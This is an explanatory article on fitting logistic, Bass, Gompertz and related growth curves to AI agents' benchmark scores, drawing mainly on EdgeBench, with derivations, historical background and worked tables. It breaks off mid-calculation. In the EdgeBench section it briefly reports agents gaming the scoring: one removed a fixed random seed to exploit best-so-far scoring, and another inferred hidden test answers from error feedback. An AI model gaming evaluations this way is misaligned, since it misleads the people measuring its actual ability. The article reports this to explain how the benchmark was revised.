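# Logistic growth laws for AI capability: self-reinforcing progress, mean-field search models and the evidence for them

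## Scores, ceilings and the logistic curve

A logistic growth law describes something that grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit, making a flattened S on a graph. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the equation in 1838 as a model of population growth, in which more parents have more children until food and land run short. Ecologists, epidemiologists and economists have used it since, and AI researchers now fit the same curve to AI systems' scores as the systems get more working time or training. The fits are often very good, but the reason is less clear. Each bit of progress may make the next easier, much as more parents have more children, or the S may have a more mundane cause, such as a test that mixes easy questions with hard ones.

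### Score and ability

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running programs, reading the results and trying again. Suppose an agent has to repair a large piece of software, and the graders have written 200 hidden tests worth half a point each. Each test is a score unit, which is a small part of the task that earns a share of the score once the agent completes it. After some hours the agent passes 90 tests, so it has 45 points out of 100.

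Nobody knows in advance what score the agent would reach with unlimited time. People who fit curves to such scores therefore estimate the ceiling, S_max, where the curve flattens, from the data along with the curve's other parameters. The normalized score, x, is the score divided by the ceiling and runs from 0 to 1. The share still missing, 1 − x, is the headroom. If the fitted ceiling is 50 points, an agent with 45 points has x = 0.9 and a headroom of 0.1. If the fitted ceiling is 60, the same 45 points give x = 0.75 and a headroom of 0.25.

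The ceiling is therefore a property of the fitted curve. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, published the fullest derivation of the curve for agents in *EdgeBench* (2026), and interprets its own fitted ceiling "not necessarily as an absolute upper bound on performance". A fitted ceiling can also change when researchers change their methods. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. They fitted S-curves to the share of problems solved. Doing the arithmetic of the model's last layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, even though the problems were no easier.

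Other limits come from the test itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep every model below 100%. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing earns about 25%. A benchmark also covers only a narrow band of difficulty. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both get zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The much later models o1 and o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, so the test would show no difference between them.

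Ho and colleagues treat a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Ability can then rise linearly without limit while the score on any one benchmark follows an S-curve and levels off. Their ability estimates for frontier models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 of their units a year, while one benchmark after another saturated. A score that flattens near the top may therefore mean only that the test doesn't have enough hard questions.

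However, "twice as able" has no clear meaning on their ability scale, because its zero is arbitrary (the difficulty of WinoGrande) and the distances between models depend heavily on the S-shape they assume. The growth laws for agents and training runs avoid some of this trouble by describing only scores, so drawing conclusions about ability from them requires a further argument.

### Three clocks

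A growth curve needs something along the bottom axis, and people easily confuse three candidates, partly because two of them come in hours.

The run clock counts the hours an agent has spent on one task. During a run, the agent's workspace (its code, notes and collected feedback) changes, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. *EdgeBench* uses the run clock for its growth law. Its agents worked for at least 12 hours on each task, and the score at any moment is the best so far, so it never falls.

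The training clock counts compute or steps within one training run, during which the model's weights change. Khatri and colleagues measure it in GPU-hours (one processor working for an hour). Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of its training.

The calendar clock plots models by release date, and each year's models are built with more chips, data and ideas than the last. The best-known example comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which estimates each model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to these horizons in February 2026 and found that growth had already passed its fastest point, on 6 June 2025. They offered this as a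 plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast. Later data count against it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models, and the series still shows exponential growth up to its last point, Claude Mythos in May 2026, eleven months after the S-curve's fastest point.

A time horizon has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score, so METR could use it to look for exponential growth. But it is an uneven measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI systems as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes a much smaller improvement in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

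Mixing up the clocks leads to mistakes. A 12-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent ran for 12 hours, because METR's method does not count how long the AI takes. Likewise, a curve that flattens over run time is not evidence of a slowdown over calendar time. In *EdgeBench*, each agent's progress slows within a run, but the number of points the best agents gain in their first two hours has doubled about every three months across releases.

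### The equation and its solution

Let τ stand for whichever clock is in use, and r for a positive constant. The logistic equation is

dx/dτ = r·x(1 − x)

The left side is how fast the normalized score rises. In the self-reinforcing interpretation, the factor x appears because the parts already achieved help the agent achieve the rest, and the factor 1 − x, the headroom, appears because the agent can gain only what it still lacks. Growth is almost exponential when x is close to 0, because the headroom is then close to 1. When x is close to 1, the headroom shrinks exponentially.

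The equation has an exact solution. Move everything with x in it to one side:

dx / (x(1 − x)) = r dτ

The fraction on the left splits into two simpler ones, since 1/(x(1 − x)) = 1/x + 1/(1 − x). Integrating both sides then gives

ln x − ln(1 − x) = r·τ + constant

Now choose the constant so that x = 1/2 at a clock reading τ_mid, and combine the logarithms:

ln(x/(1 − x)) = r·(τ − τ_mid)

Solving for x gives the familiar S-curve:

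x = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(τ − τ_mid)))

If x is the share of the ceiling that an agent has achieved, the ratio x/(1 − x) is the odds, or the achieved share divided by the missing share. At x = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. Under logistic growth, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises in a straight line over time with slope r. Each unit of time therefore multiplies the odds by e^r, whether the agent is at 5% of the ceiling or at 95%.

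An easy way to check a claimed logistic curve is therefore to plot the log-odds and see whether the line is straight. But computing x requires choosing a ceiling first. If the ceiling is 50, the agent with 45 points has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.2. If it is 60, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.1. A wrong ceiling can make a logistic curve fail the check or another curve pass it. It distorts the log-odds most at high scores, where people most want to know what comes next.

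The table gives values of the solution for r = 1, with a last column for a curve twice as steep.

| Clock reading minus midpoint | Odds, r = 1 | x, r = 1 | Speed of growth, r = 1 | x, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
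| 3 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.998 |

The midpoint is the clock reading at which the score reaches half its ceiling. The inflection is the point at which growth starts to slow down. On a logistic curve the two coincide, because x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2, where the speed is r/4. The steepness is r. The score takes about 4.4/r units of the clock to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, so doubling r halves that time.

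Well before the midpoint, the ceiling barely affects the data. At x = 0.05, a logistic curve grows only 5% more slowly than a pure exponential would, a difference that ordinary noise can easily hide. Estimates of the inflection date based on early points are therefore unreliable.

The laws that researchers fit to AI scores have one more twist: the clock is the logarithm of time or compute, a choice that needs its own justification. Putting τ = ln t into the solution turns the exponential into a power and gives the log-sigmoid law,

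S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

with β in the role of r. *EdgeBench* fits this to hours of work. Khatri and colleagues fit the same form to compute, except that their curve describes the gain over the model's starting score, so their midpoint marks half of the gain. For an agent with β = 1 and a midpoint of 4 hours, the law gives a third of the ceiling at 2 hours, half at 4 hours and two thirds at 8. It reaches 90% of the ceiling only after 36 hours, 81 times as long as it took to reach 10%.

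The inflection now depends on the scale used for hours. On a logarithmic axis, this agent's curve is an S with its inflection at 4 hours, but on a linear axis it has no inflection because it is steepest at the start and flattens from then on.

### Hazard and mean-field approximation

An epidemic is the easiest example of how a product like x(1 − x) can arise from events that happen to individuals. In what epidemiologists call the SI model, nobody recovers from the disease, so everyone is either susceptible or infected.

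A hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In an epidemic, a healthy person's hazard is their risk of catching the disease that day. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) gives the simplest form, in which the hazard is proportional to the share of the population already infected. Suppose the constant is 0.5 per day in a town of 10,000. With 100 people infected, the hazard is 0.005 per day, and there are about 50 new cases a day among the 9,900 healthy people. With 5,000 infected, the hazard is 0.25 and there are 1,250 new cases a day. With 9,900 infected, the hazard is almost 0.5, but new cases fall back to about 50 a day because only 100 people are still healthy. The epidemic therefore slows because there are fewer people left to infect, even though each healthy person's risk keeps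 rising.

If x is the infected share of the population, new cases per person arrive at a rate of 0.5·x(1 − x). This is the logistic equation, so the logarithm of the ratio of infected to healthy people rises in a straight line over time, as *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) derives.

The example assumes that every healthy person is equally likely to meet every infected one, which epidemiologists call homogeneous mixing. In reality, people mostly meet their families and colleagues. A mean-field approximation replaces each person's actual contacts with the average over the whole population, so the infected share alone determines everyone's risk. *Dynamical patterns of epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks* identifies two things this averaging leaves out. Some people have many more contacts than others, and the people around an infected person are more likely than average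 to be infected too.

How much that matters depends on the network. If everyone knows a wide range of others, the average is a decent approximation. If the town consists of tight households with few links between them, many contacts of the infected already have the disease, and the approximation predicts too fast a spread. *Phylodynamics on local sexual contact networks* reports that random-mixing models overshoot on weakly connected or highly clustered networks and perform quite well on better connected ones. The derivation in *EdgeBench* replaces people with score units, where achieved units raise the hazard of the units still missing, so the same question arises of whether the parts of a task are broadly connected or form tight clusters with few links between them.

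One can fit and extrapolate an S-curve without deriving it. Khatri and colleagues chose theirs over a power law largely because the fits were more stable. A derivation adds causes, which imply predictions about situations that nobody has plotted yet. If an agent's earlier successes speed up its later ones, wiping its workspace halfway through a run, while letting it keep its points, should slow it down. If the S-curve arises only because some score units are harder than others, and earning one doesn't help the agent earn another, the wipe should make little difference. Such predictions matter because the same formula can have more than one derivation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate log-sigmoid for training from gradual shifts in which reasoning strategy a model picks, without using a graph of score units.

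## Two assumptions: progress feeds on itself and room runs out

The logistic equation assumes that progress helps further progress and that the room left for improvement shrinks. Neither assumption produces an S-shaped curve on its own.

### Each assumption alone

Suppose first that progress feeds on itself and nothing holds it back. The rate is then proportional to x:

dx/dτ = r·x, so x = x_0·e^(rτ)

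where x_0 is the starting value. This is exponential growth. Take an agent that already passes 10 of 200 tests, with r = 0.5 per hour. It would pass 27 tests after two hours, 74 after four and 201 after six, one more than there are.

Now suppose instead that only the headroom matters:

dx/dτ = k(1 − x), so 1 − x = (1 − x_0)·e^(−kτ)

The missing share shrinks by the same proportion every hour, so the curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. Repeated guessing produces this kind of curve. If every attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% after 10 attempts and 88% after 20. *EdgeBench* uses this formula to model an agent that retries without learning.

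Psychologists have used the same curve to describe real learning. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Psychology and Mathematics Three Applications*, early theorists proposed that performance changes at a rate proportional to the change still to come, and Clark Hull built his basic learning equation on the resulting exponential. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (Lu, Marghetis and Yang, 2022) reports that people learn fastest when far from mastery, but that researchers disagree about whether an exponential or a power function better describes the slowdown. Individual learners also tend to improve in stages, with plateaus in between.

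The logistic equation multiplies the two factors for the same reason as in the epidemic. Finished parts help complete the missing ones, so each missing unit of the score is gained at a rate r·x. A share 1 − x of the units is still missing, so the score as a whole grows at a rate r·x(1 − x).

### Where the equation came from

Cramer (2003) recounts in *The origins and development of the logit model* that Verhulst's teacher Quetelet knew that exponential growth eventually leads to impossible populations, and asked him to look into it. Verhulst subtracted a resistance term from the exponential rate. When that term is proportional to the square of the population, growth is a constant times the population times the room left, which is the logistic law. In a note of 1838, Verhulst showed that the curve agreed well with figures for France, Belgium, Essex and Russia.

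Verhulst had no particular evidence for the squared term. He explained in 1845 that one could make "an infinite number of hypotheses" about how growth slows, and that he took the simplest (translated in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*).

In chemistry the two factors have a known physical cause. The product of an autocatalytic reaction speeds up the reaction, while the raw material runs out. Robertson (1908), in *Further remarks on the normal rate of growth of an individual*, compared the growth of plants with the curve for such reactions and took the agreement as support for the idea that growth is itself an autocatalytic reaction. Enriques objected that Robertson had inferred a mechanism directly from a good fit. Robertson also had to attribute weight loss in old age to separate causes, because the curve never falls.

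Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered the equation in 1920 without knowing of Verhulst. They started by assuming that a population grows in proportion to both its present size and the support that the land could still provide. They also warned that fitting a curve cannot "in and of itself demonstrate the fundamental law" behind it.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone derived an S-shaped learning function in 1930 from the idea that success strengthens the acts that led to it. His curve is symmetrical with its inflection at one half, like the logistic, but its rate is proportional to x(1 − x) raised to the power 3/2, so it isn't a logistic. In marketing, Frank Bass modelled the spread of new products in 1969. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, applied an S-curve to new technologies replacing old ones and found that it fitted a wide variety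 of cases very well.

### Self-correlated and self-reinforcing progress

All these authors had curves that fitted. What they wanted was a cause, and here two ideas need separating.

Progress is self-correlated if its rate rises and falls with the progress already made, whatever the cause. The record of an undisturbed run is enough to check this. Shrinking headroom slows progress in any case, so the clearest check uses the hazard, which is the rate divided by 1 − x.

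Progress is self-reinforcing if it causes further progress to come faster. Testing this requires an experiment that gives the agent some finished score units partway through, changes nothing else, and checks whether the hazard of the missing units goes up.

The correlation can occur without any reinforcement. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 alarm clocks, most set for around 7:00, and the settings happen to be spread so that the share x that have gone off by m minutes after 7:00 is 1/(1 + e^(−m/10)). By 6:40, 119 clocks have gone off and the rate is about 10 a minute. By 7:00, 500 have gone off and the rate is 25 a minute. The hazard for a clock that has not yet gone off is always 0.1·x per minute, so the clocks follow the logistic equation exactly.

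At 6:40 someone sets off 300 randomly chosen silent clocks by hand, which raises x from 0.12 to 0.42. The rate then drops to about 7 a minute, because fewer silent clocks are left and each still rings at its set time. If ringing were contagious, as the self-reinforcing interpretation of the equation requires, the rate would jump to about 24 a minute.

One can write the speed of any S-curve as a function of its current value x, because a smooth curve that always rises passes through each value only once. The biologist Michael Savageau noted that the running total of any probability distribution has the properties of limited growth, so there are as many candidate growth laws as there are distributions. Cheng and colleagues fitted a log-sigmoid to training runs, and its slope is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of the fitted gain already made. This follows from differentiating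 the formula, so it would hold even if the model's earlier gains had contributed nothing to its later ones.

Even the factor x can disappear when the clock changes. For a log-sigmoid with β = 1, the score in ordinary hours is x = t/(t + t_mid), and its rate of change is

dx/dt = (1 − x)²/t_mid

This describes the same curve using headroom squared, with no factor of x. Interpreting the x in the logarithmic version as help from earlier progress therefore requires a reason to think that logarithmic time is the right time scale.

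Research on human intelligence has a similar problem. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman attributed this to a common cause, general intelligence. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed instead that the abilities help one another grow, and wrote a logistic equation for each ability with added terms for these effects. Rosell-Tarragó, Cozzo and Díaz-Guilera (2018), in *A complex network framework to model cognition*, tried this kind of model on several networks of abilities and could always reproduce the positive correlations. The correlations alone therefore can't show whether the abilities help one another or share a cause.

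### Are the factors straight lines?

The logistic equation also assumes that both factors are linear, so doubling progress doubles its contribution to growth, and growth at a given level of progress is proportional to the room left. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule gave a simple test of the headroom factor. The test plots the percentage growth rate, which is the growth rate divided by the current size, against the size. Logistic growth gives a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at the ceiling, so the test doesn't require choosing a ceiling in advance. If the percentage growth rate rises steadily instead, the simple logistic is wrong, and Yule suggested that the data might come from a mixture of two populations.

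The test needs data from far enough up the curve. According to the census figures that Verhulst used, the population of the United States grew by 35.0%, 36.4%, 33.1%, 33.5% and 32.6% in the five decades after 1790. Pearl and Reed later fitted a ceiling of 197 million. With that ceiling, the growth rate should have fallen by about a twentieth over those decades. It did fall by roughly that much, but it fell by more between the second and third decades alone.

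More data did not make the estimated ceiling reliable. Pearl and Reed's curve fitted the US population well from 1790 to 1910, when the population was 92 million, but Cramer puts the later population at about 270 million. The estimate also depends on the choice of resistance term. Verhulst first chose a term for simplicity and estimated a ceiling of 6.6 million for Belgium. In 1847 he changed the term and got 9.5 million, which is more than 40% higher and much closer to the 10.2 million that Cramer gives for 2003.

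One good argument for linear headroom comes from *Modeling Risk of Extreme Events in Generalized Verhulst Models*, by Brilhante, Gomes and Pestana. They assume that each new member of a population uses up a fixed amount of a resource, so the remaining resource falls linearly as the population grows. If growth per head is proportional to what remains, the population grows logistically. The equivalent assumption for an agent is that each score unit it has not yet gained stays as easy to reach as it was at the start. This seems unlikely if agents gain the easy units first.

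The self-reinforcing factor is linear only if every finished unit adds the same amount of help, however many the agent already has. If finished units help only in pairs, as when a feature needs both a working parser and a working database, the factor is closer to x². With linear headroom, this moves the inflection from one half to two thirds. If the help overlaps, so that the agent learns nearly as much from a few working examples as from fifty, the factor levels off. One such form is x/(x + a) with a small constant a, which puts the inflection at x = 0.23 when a = 0.1.

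Plotting the hazard against x tests this factor. The logistic gives a straight line through the origin, pure guessing gives a flat line, and overlapping help gives a curve that becomes less steep as x grows. But calculating the hazard means dividing by the missing share, so this test, unlike Yule's, depends on having the right ceiling.

### Starting from nothing

The logistic rate is zero at x = 0. An agent that has finished nothing has no earlier work to help it, so it never makes progress. Similarly, an epidemic can't start in a population until someone brings in the disease.

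*EdgeBench* avoids the problem by measuring time on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, t = 0 lies infinitely far to the left, so the score only approaches zero as one goes back in time. On a linear time scale, something has to start the process.

Bass supplied it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tests a model of first-time purchases on eleven products. He made a customer's hazard of buying depend partly on how many others had already bought:

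dx/dτ = (p + q·x)(1 − x)

Here x is the share of eventual buyers who have bought. *The Bass Model*, a marketing text, calls p the coefficient of innovation or external influence. p is the chance per unit time that someone who has not yet bought, and who knows no buyers, will buy, while q measures how strongly previous buyers influence others to buy. For an agent, p would be the chance per hour of completing a score unit with an empty workspace, using only what the model learned in training.

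With p = 0 this is the logistic equation again, and with q = 0 it is headroom alone. Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to x and setting the result to zero puts the inflection at

x = 1/2 − p/(2q)

which is always below one half. If p is at least as large as q, there is no inflection and growth slows from the beginning. An agent that brings most of what it needs to a task would therefore show no S even if its own progress helped it a little.

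The Bass curve is a logistic with its lower end cut off. Substituting z = (x + p/q)/(1 + p/q) turns the Bass equation into dz/dτ = (p + q)·z(1 − z). The full logistic has its lower limit at x = −p/q, below zero, so the Bass curve starts partway up.

A positive q still doesn't prove imitation. If televisions get steadily cheaper while more people buy them, the hazard of buying rises along with the number of owners, and a fitted q will reflect that rise.

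### Gompertz and Richards

The Gompertz law, named after the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz, has a different brake:

dx/dτ = c·x·ln(1/x)

The headroom here is a matter of multiples. Going from 1% of the ceiling to 10% uses up exactly half of the logarithmic room, although it covers only 9% of the distance. Growth therefore slows much earlier than on a logistic, and the inflection comes at x = 1/e, or about 0.37. The solution is

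ln(1/x) = ln(1/x_0)·e^(−cτ)

so the percentage growth rate, c·ln(1/x), decays exponentially with the clock.

This could have two different causes. There may be a fixed ceiling, with growth slowing as the remaining multiple shrinks. Or there may be no ceiling, and the proportional growth rate may fall by a constant fraction every hour, regardless of the level reached. In the second case, doubling the starting value doubles the final one, whereas with a fixed ceiling a higher start only means reaching the same final value sooner. The two causes produce identical curves unless the starting value is changed.

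The logistic and Gompertz curves fit almost equally well, but *EdgeBench* prefers the logistic for its causal explanation. It argues that Gompertz growth is explosive when x is tiny, whereas an agent has to make some initial progress before it can improve quickly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The percentage growth rate does rise without limit as x approaches zero, but the absolute rate, c·x·ln(1/x), still goes to zero, and a Gompertz process that starts at exactly zero stays there, just like a logistic one.

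The Richards law, after the plant physiologist F. J. Richards, makes the brake adjustable:

dx/dτ = r·x(1 − x^θ)

With θ = 1 the equation is the logistic. When θ is large, growth per unit of x stays close to its full rate until x nears the ceiling. At θ = 5, it is still 97% of the full rate when x is at half the ceiling. If θ shrinks towards zero while r grows so that r·θ stays equal to c, the equation becomes Gompertz's. The inflection is at a fraction (1 + θ)^(−1/θ) of the ceiling, which is 0.44 for θ = 0.5 and 0.58 for θ = 2.

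AI researchers have used such a curve too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to training compute, using both a logistic and a version with a shape parameter of 1.2. The second curve differs only slightly from the logistic, since its inflection stays within 0.02 of one half under either of the usual ways of writing the parameter.

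| Law | Rate of change | Inflection | A cause that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom only | k(1 − x) | None | Independent attempts |
| Logistic | r·x(1 − x) | 0.5 | Every finished unit helps equally, and missing units stay equally reachable |
| Bass | (p + q·x)(1 − x) | 1/2 − p/(2q), or none if p ≥ q | The same, plus gains that need no earlier progress |
| Gompertz | c·x·ln(1/x) | 0.37 | Room that shrinks in multiples, or an engine that runs down |
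| Richards | r·x(1 − x^θ) | (1 + θ)^(−1/θ) | A brake that works early (small θ) or late (large θ) |

The inflection point alone doesn't show which assumptions in the table hold. Gompertz growth has its inflection at 0.37, but so does growth with linear headroom and overlapping help, x/(x + a) with a = 0.51. Thurstone's function, like the logistic, has its inflection at one half, though neither of its factors is linear.

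### The same start, three laws

The agent in the earlier example, which has 200 tests to pass, starts with 10 passing and initially gains 4.75 tests an hour. With a ceiling of 200 tests, logistic growth gives this starting rate when r = 0.5, and Gompertz growth does when c = 0.159. Bass growth gives the same rate with, for example, p = 0.01 and q = 0.3.

| Hours | Logistic | Bass | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
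| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| 4 | 56 | 41 | 41 |
| 8 | 148 | 99 | 86 |
| 12 | 191 | 155 | 128 |
| 16 | 199 | 185 | 158 |
| 24 | 200 | 199 | 187 |

For the first four hours, Bass and Gompertz stay within about one test of each other, a difference too small to detect in a real experiment. By hour 12 they differ by 27 tests. The logistic pulls ahead early because its growth depends entirely on x and its slowing term is still weak at 41 or 56 tests.

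If the agent starts with no tests passed, the logistic and Gompertz columns stay at zero. The Bass agent passes its first two tests in about an hour and has passed 10 after about three hours.

### Headroom in the GATE model

The choice between linear and logarithmic headroom also matters in forecasting. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in AI raises computing power, automates work and changes the economy. Progress in the model comes partly from hardware efficiency, H, the computation per year that a dollar buys, and partly from better software. Both have ceilings, because chips run into physical limits such as the minimum energy a computation needs, and some algorithms already run as fast as theory allows.

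*GATE* multiplies the growth rate that hardware would otherwise have, g, by a headroom factor:

Λ = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

H_0 is the efficiency at the start of the simulation and H_max is the ceiling. The factor is 1 at the start and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The same kind of factor applies to software.

To see which growth law this is, divide hardware efficiency by its ceiling, so that x = H/H_max. The top of the fraction becomes ln(1/x) and the bottom becomes the constant ln(1/x_0). The growth equation is then

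dx/dt = (g / ln(1/x_0))·x·ln(1/x)

If g is constant, this is Gompertz growth with c = g/ln(1/x_0).

Suppose that the ceiling on hardware efficiency is 1,000 times today's level and that unhindered growth would be 30% a year, compounded continuously. With the logarithmic factor, growth halves to 15% after 16 years, when efficiency has risen about 32-fold and is only 3% of the ceiling. Growth at that level would still be at 97% of its full rate with the linear factor. Hardware would reach half its ceiling after 23 years with the linear factor and after 53 with the logarithmic one. *GATE* gives physical and mathematical reasons for a ceiling, but they don't determine how early the slowdown should begin.

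In *GATE*, g rises with research spending. It also depends on H, through a parameter that users can set so that past progress makes further research either easier (economists call this "standing on shoulders") or harder ("fishing out"). The self-reinforcing assumption is therefore set separately from the headroom, and feedback from AI into research enters through the spending.

The same model also contains a logistic curve that can be explained without self-reinforcing progress. Because computers give off heat, *GATE* limits usable computing power to Q/(1 + Q/C_L), where Q is the installed stock and C_L is the most that the planet could cool. If the stock grows exponentially, usable computing power follows an exact logistic curve, levelling off even though the stock keeps growing at the same rate.

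## How agents' scores rise over long runs

Most of the evidence that agents' scores follow a logistic curve comes from one benchmark, *EdgeBench*, which contains 134 long tasks in six families. On the tasks for which ByteDance Seed recorded human effort, experts took an average of 57 hours per task and 320 hours on the longest. The designers looked for tasks that no current agent could finish and left out those whose difficulty is mainly visual, such as operating a graphical interface.

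| Family | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.8 after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Forecasting battery health | 48.5 |
| Software engineering | 36 | Designing a processor | 67.4 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | Routing delivery vehicles | 36.5 |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | Auditing insurance claims for fraud | 47.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Machine-checked proof of the Prime Number Theorem | 55.0 |
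| Games | 8 | NetHack, a dungeon game | 39.3 |

### Feedback and hidden scoring

The agent works in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with the starting code, documentation and some tools for checking its own work. It can run tests, read the errors and revise its code any number of times. To get an official score, it submits its files to a judge server, which copies them into a second container and runs hidden tests there. The server returns the feedback the task allows, such as a pass rate or a list of failed tests, but not the tests themselves. The system also scores the agent's workspace at fixed intervals without notifying the agent, so researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

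ByteDance Seed ran five models from the first half of 2026 on every task in *EdgeBench*, three times each, for 12 hours a run. These runs produced 402 curves per model and took about 24,000 of the study's roughly 38,000 hours.

Counting only the best score so far rewards luck as well as skill. While the benchmark was in development, an agent playing NetHack noticed that more variable results improved its chance of one very good game, so it removed a fixed random seed. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. On a fluid dynamics task, another agent worked out the hidden answers from the errors reported for more than 400 submissions. It got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission that used a physics model got 0.165. The designers revised or dropped the affected tasks and limited the feedback and the number of submissions, but they acknowledge that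 these changes don't rule out every such trick.

The clock also keeps running when a model's service fails. GPT-5.4 had many more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, so its late scores may partly reflect the service's reliability.

### Smooth averages and jagged tasks

For each model, *EdgeBench* averages the curves over all 134 tasks and fits the log-sigmoid law to the average. R², the share of the variation in the scores that the fitted curve accounts for, is at least 0.997 for all five models. It is at least 0.993 on longer runs (28 hours with four models on 80 tasks, and 72 hours with two models on 18 tasks). The law also fits each of the six task families, although the averages for small families are noisier.

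Single tasks look quite different. ByteDance Seed has released 51 of the tasks with each model's scores, and the table shows some of them. Each row is already an average over up to three runs.

| Task and model | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 10 h | 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC compiler runtime, Opus 4.8 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Packing irregular shapes, Opus 4.8 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
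| Fermat's Last Theorem (regular case), Opus 4.8 | 31.0 | 41.8 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (regular case), GPT-5.5 | 43.7 | 48.3 | 50.6 | 66.7 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| NetHack, GLM-5.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 15.3 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

The packing score rises almost in a straight line for ten hours, while the compiler score hardly moves after the second hour. On Fermat's Last Theorem, both models had 50.6 points at hour 6. Opus 4.8 stayed there, but GPT-5.5 gained 24.5 points in the next four hours. The proof may have a hard step at that point.

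A few of the published scores fall, which a best-so-far score can't do. For example, GLM-5.1's score drops from 9.4 to 6.6 between hours 4 and 6 on a wireless power layout task. The most likely explanation is that the number of valid runs in the average changed.

*EdgeBench* finds that the error of the fit falls steadily as the average includes more tasks, from one to all 134. The law therefore describes the benchmark average and does little to predict how an agent will progress on any particular task.

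### Why R² is so high

An R² of 0.998 is weaker evidence for the formula than it sounds, because many formulas would get a high R² on averaged best-so-far scores. These scores can never fall, and averaging removes most of the jumps. Neighbouring points on the curve also come from the same runs, so they are not independent tests of the formula. R² compares the formula's errors with those of a flat line, which fits very badly when scores rise throughout.

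Opus 4.8's average scores show why a high R² is weak evidence for a particular growth curve. At two-hour intervals, the scores were 39.0, 45.7, 48.1, 49.8, 50.9 and 51.3. A straight line against the logarithm of time fits them with an R² of 0.97, even though the line has no ceiling and the scores clearly bend away from it.

Comparing the errors of different formulas is more informative. *EdgeBench* fitted five formulas to the 12-, 28- and 72-hour averages and calculated each formula's root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical distance between curve and data, in points on the 100-point scale.

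| Formula | RMSE | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | Logistic growth in log time |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | A bell curve of difficulties in log time |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | Gompertz growth in log time |
| Weibull | 0.404 | A hazard that depends only on hours elapsed |
| Log-linear | 0.717 | Constant gain per unit of log time, with no ceiling |

The straight line does much worse than the other curves. It has two adjustable parameters where the others have three, but that can't explain a gap this large, so the flattening is real. The four S-curves are almost tied. The log-sigmoid beats the Weibull curve by 0.014 points, a small difference given that Opus 4.8 gained 0.4 points in its last two hours.

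The near-tie with Weibull matters most for the claim that progress is self-reinforcing, because a law without self-reinforcement fits the averages nearly as well as one built on it. Under the Weibull formula, the chance of gaining a missing score unit depends on how long the agent has been working, not on what it has already achieved. *EdgeBench* describes its preference for the log-sigmoid as "not an empirical exclusion" and supports that preference partly with a separate experiment in which continuous runs outperformed repeated restarts.

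### A fit by hand

A rough fit needs only three scores. The following numbers are a hand calculation from the published averages, not ByteDance Seed's own parameters. Taking the reciprocal of the log-sigmoid law gives

1/S = 1/S_max + c·t^(−β), where c = t_mid^β / S_max

Each doubling of the time divides the last term by 2^β. Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours are therefore enough to find β:

1/39.0 − 1/45.7 = 0.003759

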